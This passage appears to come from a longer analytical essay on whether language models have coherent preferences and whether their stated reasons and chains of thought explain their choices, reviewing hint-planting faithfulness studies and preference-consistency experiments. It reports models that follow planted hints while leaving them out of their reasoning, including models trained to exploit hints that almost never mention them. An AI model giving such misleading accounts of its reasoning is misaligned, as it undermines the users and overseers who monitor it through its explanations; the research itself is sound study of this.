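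That test compares a model's probabilities with its decisions. Other researchers have compared the probabilities with one another, as in the example of rain in London and Paris. In "Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models" (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that models' probabilities for related events often broke the laws of probability in ways that resemble human errors. In "Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by how much a trader could gain by exploiting it, as in a Dutch book. They also found that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Both studies predate the strongest current models, so they do not show how incoherent those models' probabilities are.

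### Judging what somebody else would pay

Companies also use language models to work out what their customers want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked each model 300 questions, fifteen times each. The answers are evidence of what the model believes about the described person's desires, not of the model's own desires.

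Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for flight A and $420 for flight B. If A is on sale for $220 and B for $360, she would be $80 better off buying A and only $60 better off buying B, so B would have to be $20 cheaper for her to be indifferent. But when asked directly what change in B's price would make her indifferent, the model answers that B could cost $30 more. No single assignment of values to the flights fits all these answers, since the first two imply that she should buy A and the third implies that she should buy B.

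Ford and colleagues looked for any assignment of dollar values that would reproduce a model's average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups, by product and by description of the person. For five models, they could reject every possible assignment in all nine groups, and for Qwen 3.6 27B they could do so in four. The best assignment was typically wrong by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the model clearly favoured opposite options under the two ways of asking.

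If the model's answers are averages over what the person might want, its uncertainty about her does not explain the mismatch, because the average difference between two values equals the difference between their averages. Medians need not follow this rule, so a model that reported medians could fail the test even if its opinions were coherent. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much she has spent. Neither point seems likely to explain the large errors for hotels. The results resemble those of Lichtenstein and Slovic, whose subjects ranked the same bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we cannot say whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

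### Whether stronger models are more coherent

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known claim about coherence in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They had models choose between descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Wang and colleagues confirmed both findings for choices between questions that the model then had to answer. For choices between occupational tasks, more capable models again had stronger preferences, but the evidence that they had fewer cycles is weak if the strongly biased models are excluded.

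Other measures do not clearly support the claim. The table gives some of Buchanan and Foster's results for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The third column shows how stable the odds between two options stayed when a worse third option was added, with 1 meaning no change. The last column shows how far the model's scores move when an investment's estimated utility rises by one unit.

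| Model | Transitivity | Unaffected by a third option | Size of score changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 |

In every family, the larger model did worse on the test with a third option, but it also had larger score changes, which lower the result. Halving all of Gemma 4's scores would leave its ranking of the investments unchanged but raise a result of 0.122 to about 0.41. A model that gave every option the same score would get a perfect 1. Because the measure partly penalises definite preferences, we cannot conclude from it that larger models are less coherent.

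The number of rejections can be misleading in a similar way. Qwen had the fewest rejections in the test of what people would pay, but its errors for hotels were the largest. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to distinguish from chance. There is therefore good evidence that more capable models have fewer cycles in some forced choices, but much less evidence that they are more coherent in general.

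### Whose choices they are

Suppose a model picks question A over B in one conversation, B over C in another and C over A in a third. A person who did this would have contradicted herself, but no single conversation with the model contains the whole cycle. The conversations share the model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a network would hold in its weights, from attitudes active at a particular moment, which would be in its current activity. On this view, the cycle counts against ascribing one lasting ranking to the weights, but it does not show that the model had inconsistent preferences at any one time.

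A researcher could instead ask all three questions in a single conversation. The model could then read its earlier answers and agree with them, as the subjects in Davidson and Marschak's pilot study did when they remembered theirs, so its consistency may be just copying. Inconsistency between separate conversations may be partly chance. Wang and colleagues had models choose at random, in proportion to the probability they gave each answer, and showed each pair once, so even a model with a stable ranking could produce some cycles.

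The agent might also be a character that the model is playing. In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds discuss a game of twenty questions in which a model says that it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. If researchers then generate the final answer several times from the same point, the model may name a different object each time, each compatible with its earlier replies. An interpreter who watched only one game would wrongly credit the model with thinking of a particular object all along.

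Instructions and training can also change a model's preferences. When Yamin and colleagues told models which costs to use, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, though for GPT-5 they moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of cases with extended reasoning and 25 per cent with little reasoning. Buchanan and Foster retrained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices closely fitted that attitude. If instructions can change a model's preferences so easily, the ones it shows without instructions may belong to a default role.

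A lawyer pursues her clients' aims at work, but she also has aims of her own. Wang and colleagues looked for such aims in language models by telling them to write about anything they wanted. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative. This regularity across twenty models is striking, but an invitation to write freely is still a prompt, and the models may have produced the kind of essay that usually follows one. Testing whether the same preferences persist across several roles would give better evidence that they belong to the model and not to one character.

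### What a coherence score can show about attitudes

Forced choice makes it easy for a program to score well on transitivity without wanting anything. Suppose that a program always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. It chooses cocoa over coffee, coffee over tea and cocoa over tea. Its choices will never form a circle, however many drinks we offer, so a utility function fits them all. But if we write "hot chocolate" instead of "cocoa", the program will switch to coffee. This change of wording reveals that the program responds to spelling rather than to the drinks, which the transitivity score cannot reveal.

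A forced choice also hides the absence of a preference. Someone with no opinion about two investments can say so, but a model told to reply with A or B can't do this within the instructions. Buchanan and Foster's measure of completeness records only whether the model gives one of the permitted replies, so a model that had no preference and chose between A and B at random would get a perfect score.

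A high score is therefore better evidence of attitudes when the options are varied, when the choices stay the same under rewording and reordering, and when they predict new choices. Davidson would still ask how the model interacts with the things its words are about, which consistent choices alone can't establish. But for Lederman and Mahowald's interpretationist, passing such tests would be part of what it is to have attitudes. Chalmers's approach could add evidence that the same internal state guides the choice when the wording changes, which would help rule out explanations like the alphabetical one.

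A model with a low score may still have attitudes. People can favour one option when choosing and another when pricing, yet they still have preferences. The score may also be low because the researcher described the options too coarsely, treated several characters as one agent, or mistook position bias for preference. But if a model's choices changed with every change of wording, there would be no reason to ascribe one desire to it rather than another. Current models are more consistent than that. They reliably prefer higher returns at lower risk, though how strongly they prefer one option often depends on how the researcher presents it.

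Desires should also affect more than choices between two options. If a woman always chose the same reward but never worked harder to get it, we would begin to doubt that she wanted it. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman used models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

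## Whether reported reasons fit and explain the actions

An agent can often say why it made a choice. Suppose a company's software assistant, which runs on a language model, orders printer paper from a supplier, Northway, and reports that it chose Northway for the price. We can ask two questions about this *reported reason*. The first is whether it fits the assistant's behaviour, meaning that a desire to save money and a belief that Northway was cheaper would favour the order and be consistent with the assistant's other choices. The second is whether the reported reason caused the assistant to place the order.

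Davidson separated the question of whether a reason fits an action from whether it explains the action in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Someone can have a desire and a belief that favour an act, perform the act, and still do it for a different reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of a man who wants to watch his favourite show but turns on the television because he is lonely and wants company. Either reason would make sense of the act, but Davidson argued that loneliness is the reason he turned it on only if it caused him to do so.

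At the time, many philosophers denied that reasons were causes. A. I. Melden held that we explain a driver's raised arm by redescribing it as signalling a turn, which places it in a familiar pattern. Davidson replied that the pattern could be there even if the driver had raised his arm for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend. Others objected that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson answered that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if she cannot say which blows will break which windows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has described the causal view as dominant in this debate.

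Davidson later admitted that being caused by a reason is not quite enough to make a movement an action done for that reason. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason.

If reasons are causes, people can be wrong about their own reasons. In another of Davidson's examples, someone poisoning Charles wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely report the kinder motive and be mistaken about which one caused his action.

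### Checking the assistant's reason

Northway charged £410 for the paper, and its only rival, Calder, quoted £440. A buyer who wanted to spend less and had read both quotes would have chosen Northway, so the assistant's reason fits the order. This is a weak result, although the reason could have failed if Calder had been cheaper. Northway is also the better-known brand, and a preference for it would fit the order equally well.

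We then look at ten further orders and find that the assistant bought from the cheaper supplier every time. If it had picked between the two suppliers at random, this would happen only once in 1,024 such sets of orders, on average. The reason now fits the pattern, but Northway was cheaper in all ten orders, so "it always buys from Northway" fits equally well. Another hundred orders like these would not help us decide between the two explanations, because Northway would be the cheaper supplier in every one.

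So we send the original request repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and change only the prices or only the names. We also list the suppliers in random order. The table gives invented results for three assistants that made the same eleven orders and reported the same reason. It shows how often each chose Northway in 20 attempts. In the last row, X and Y replace the suppliers' names, and the numbers are for X.

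| Version of the request | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 | Assistant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northway £30 cheaper | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Same price | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Northway £30 dearer | 0 | 20 | 17 |
| Northway £150 dearer | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Names hidden, X £30 cheaper | 20 | 10 | 19 |

Price explains the first assistant's order. That assistant chooses the lower price whichever brand offers it, and has no preference when the prices are equal. Price does not explain the second assistant's order, because that assistant buys from Northway at almost any price and chooses at random when it cannot see the names.

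The third assistant is like the poisoner with two motives. Either the £30 saving or the brand would have been enough on its own for it to make the same choice. We can't tell from these results which of the two led to the original order. But "I chose it for the price" would be misleading if it led someone to expect the assistant to switch to Calder when Calder became £30 cheaper.

Even the first result shows only that the lower price led to the choice. A program that picks the smaller number on the page, whatever it refers to, would produce the same results. We could quote one supplier's price per box and the other's per sheet, to see whether the assistant still finds the cheaper paper. Success would be better evidence that it is comparing costs, although whether we should say it wants to save money also depends on the wider evidence for ascribing desires to it.

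### People who name the wrong cause

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) collects the best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers praised features of the stockings, and none mentioned position. Nearly all denied that position had affected them when asked about it directly.

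In another study, students memorised word pairs, some of which included "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, they were more likely than other students to name Tide. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. These reasons fit the choice, and the students may have believed them.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations with those of observers who had only read or heard about the situation, and the two groups gave similar answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their behaviour, rather than observing them, from common assumptions about what usually causes what. On this view, even a correct report may be a lucky guess that a stranger could have made.

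The main criticism is that the experimenters asked people about something they could not have known. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the effect appeared only when the experimenters compared many people, and each participant had experienced only one condition. A shopper who saw a single row of stockings could hardly tell what she would have chosen from a different row.

The shoppers' reasons may also have been true but incomplete. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that people inspected the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have affected the choice by affecting how shoppers compared the pairs. If a shopper picked the last pair because its knit seemed finer, the knit was a real cause of her choice, even though it would not have seemed finer if that pair had come first.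 Her reason left out the earlier effect of the pair's position.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately when they speak them aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps that comes before the answer, and they can also explain an answer after giving it. The chain of thought resembles thinking aloud in its timing, but we need evidence to decide whether it is also more accurate than the later explanation.

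### Comparing principles with choices

One way to test a model's reported reasons is to ask the model which principles it holds and then check whether its choices follow them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on sixteen values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, and ranked the values by its answers. They then made a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 written dilemmas that set values against each other. They compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

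The result depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, with those answers left out of the ranking, but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

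The first figure might suggest that the model did not mean what it said, and the second that it mostly did. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to removing weak preferences, which a forced choice makes look firm. This is plausible, but many answers were left out. At least 48 per cent of every model's answers to the abstract questions were neutral, and for some models nearly all were. The 0.7 therefore describes only the opinions the model stated. The figures near zero are also hard to interpret, because models that mostly answer "depends" leave too few choices to rank.

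A low correlation can also arise when people are sincere. A woman who ranks honesty above kindness may still keep quiet about a surprise party, because doing so is barely dishonest. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the stated principles produced the choices. As in the second stage of the supplier case, the reason would fit the pattern, but something else might fit it too.

In a further test, Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. If the ranking guides the choices, making it more prominent should bring the choices closer to it. The match improved for a few models but got worse for many, including all the Claude models they tested. This may be because a list of sixteen values is hard to apply to a dilemma, but the result doesn't support the idea that the stated ranking was guiding the choices.

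It is also doubtful whether answers to dilemmas count as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which a model had to imagine controlling a runaway trolley. The model had no reason to think it faced a real choice, so its answer was closer to another statement about values. The same objection applies to the 3,000 dilemmas. A comparison with tasks the model then has to do would be more informative.

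### Planting a hint

A second kind of test changes one factor and checks both the answer and the explanation. An experimenter gives a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches from A to B, the professor's opinion has apparently changed the answer. The experimenter then reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor.

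Miles Turpin and colleagues made this method well known in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always the first option. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose the first option for the new question, and wrote plausible arguments for it that rarely mentioned this pattern. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay, explains that this rules out the simplest account of written reasoning, in which the question affects the answer only through what the model writes.

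Those models were not trained to reason at length. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models that were. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more often but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

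Young extended the test to twelve models whose developers publish their weights. He asked them 498 questions with and without hints, always hinting at a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of its cases, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

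The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are identified. For his main figures, Young used a language model that classified whether the reasoning relied on the hint. He also used a second method, which searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table compares the two methods.

| What the hint said | Single judge | Word search and panel |
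|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the file lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods nearly agree about the grader but differ greatly about the professor. A model might write that the professor favours B, say it will work the problem out itself, and then argue for B. The word search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint might not. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve by the word search but seventh by the single judge.

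Readers who see only a model's final answer learn less than those who see its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time and in their final answers about 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. But a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning, so this gap alone does not show that the models were hiding anything.

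A failure on the hint test counts only if the hint changed the answer, which one comparison cannot establish. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it whenever the wording changes, and with three other options it would land on the hinted one about a third of the time. Young set the models to give their most probable answer, which reduces chance variation but does not remove the effect of wording. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how many switches to expect from a change in wording alone. A model that mentions every hint will also pass, even if it credits hints that made no difference, so a good test needs both cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where it did not.

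### Whether an unmentioned hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's answer results from an enormous number of small calculations, and no readable text could include every influence on it, so an explanation can leave one out without being false.

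They first repeated the usual finding with three small models, whose explanations failed the hint test at least 80 per cent of the time. They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. This test showed that up to 60 per cent of the failed explanations mattered to the answer, depending on the model and the hint. In another, they retrained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning. Among the cases where this test could be applied, at least half of the failed explanations mattered to the answer for one of the models.

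These results show that the written reasoning often affected the answer, but not that it named what produced the answer. Suppose a hint leads a model to write an argument for B, and the argument then leads it to answer B. Removing the argument may change the answer, but the hint is still the reason the model argued for B and not for C. Zaman and Srivastava find evidence that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Similarly, the knit may have influenced the shoppers' choices, as they said, even if something they didn't mention led them to favour it.

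Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance over sixteen attempts was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. When the hint was in a file tag or in marks beside the answers, extra attempts hardly raised it. They take the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only one explanation out of ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81, of mentioning it at least once in sixteen. The measure shows that such a model can mention the hint, but a user normally reads only one explanation, which would omit the hint nine times in ten.

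*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) rightly warns against the opposite mistake. A hint test establishes that the answer changed and that the reasoning did not mention the hint, but not that the model settled on the answer first and then wrote an argument to suit it. The hint might have made the model look at B again and find a good argument, which would now convince it without the professor. We could investigate this by changing the hint to C. If the model then argues just as confidently for C, the merits of the argument for B did not decide its answer. Young's hints always pointed to wrong answers, so good arguments were seldom available, and the models probably did not find one in most cases.

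Whether the omission is a real failure depends on what the explanation leads a reader to expect. "I chose B because of the second clause" suggests that the model would choose B whenever the second clause was there. If the model chooses B only when a professor recommends it, the explanation is misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Omitting an influence that would not have changed the answer matters much less. The test selects cases where the answer changed, so most of the omissions it finds are serious, provided that the hint caused the change.

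An unfaithful chain of thought may still be useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that developers mostly need to know whether the chain of thought contains enough information to monitor the model. METR recommends treating it as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer. For instance, a model may need to write down the steps of a long calculation, but it can be influenced by a professor's opinion without writing anything. This is a good reason not to discard written reasoning because of the hint tests, though the reasons a model gives may still be false.

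### Predicting what the model will do next

If what matters is what an explanation leads a reader to expect, we can test that directly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave a model a case such as a description of a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two respects. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. If a₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

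(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent scores 0.3, because it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. Explanations that make predictions worse score below zero.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores between 0.11 and 0.37, but between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle fitted the first choice, but the second choice is strong evidence that the principle did not explain the first.

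Mayne and colleagues also repeated the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had made with observers, and got the opposite result. They replaced the model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more helpful, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the same training could lead a model both to give weight to age and to write about age, without the model observing anything about how it decided. Either way, the model's explanation contains information about the model that an outsider's explanation lacks.

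A stated reason can predict actions well without being the true one. If the assistant always buys from Northway, "for the price" will correctly predict every order as long as Northway is the cheapest. The altered cases must therefore include some where the stated reason and its likely rivals predict different actions. Mayne and colleagues drew their cases from real data, which keeps them realistic, but features that usually occur together in the data may then rarely occur separately in the cases.

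The predictor can also make the test unreliable. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used as a predictor may work out the answer without using the explanation. If it would have guessed correctly anyway, even an excellent explanation will appear useless. People may also use an explanation differently from a language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore collected predictions from both people and language models before and after they saw the explanations.

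Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes without relying on planted hints. Their system searches a model's replies for surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt and collects new replies to see what makes a difference. For example, Gemma 3 27B described a short computer function meant to pick a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies and once gave it as 2 to 9. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one reply in 30 was wrong.

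The researchers used such experiments to test three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or as a list of features. None of the tools helped a predictor judge which edits would change the behaviour. The descriptions usually included both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Davidson's distinction therefore also applies inside the model, since finding a representation of "max" there would not show that it caused the mistake.

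Karvonen and colleagues also caution against relying on hint tests alone. They cite a training method that improved models' explanations by 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They had more success training models on the results of their own experiments. A model learned to say whether an edit would change its behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt, including hints it had not seen in training. They do not claim that the model introspects. It may have learned general facts about what influences models like itself, much as the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies knew what usually influences people.
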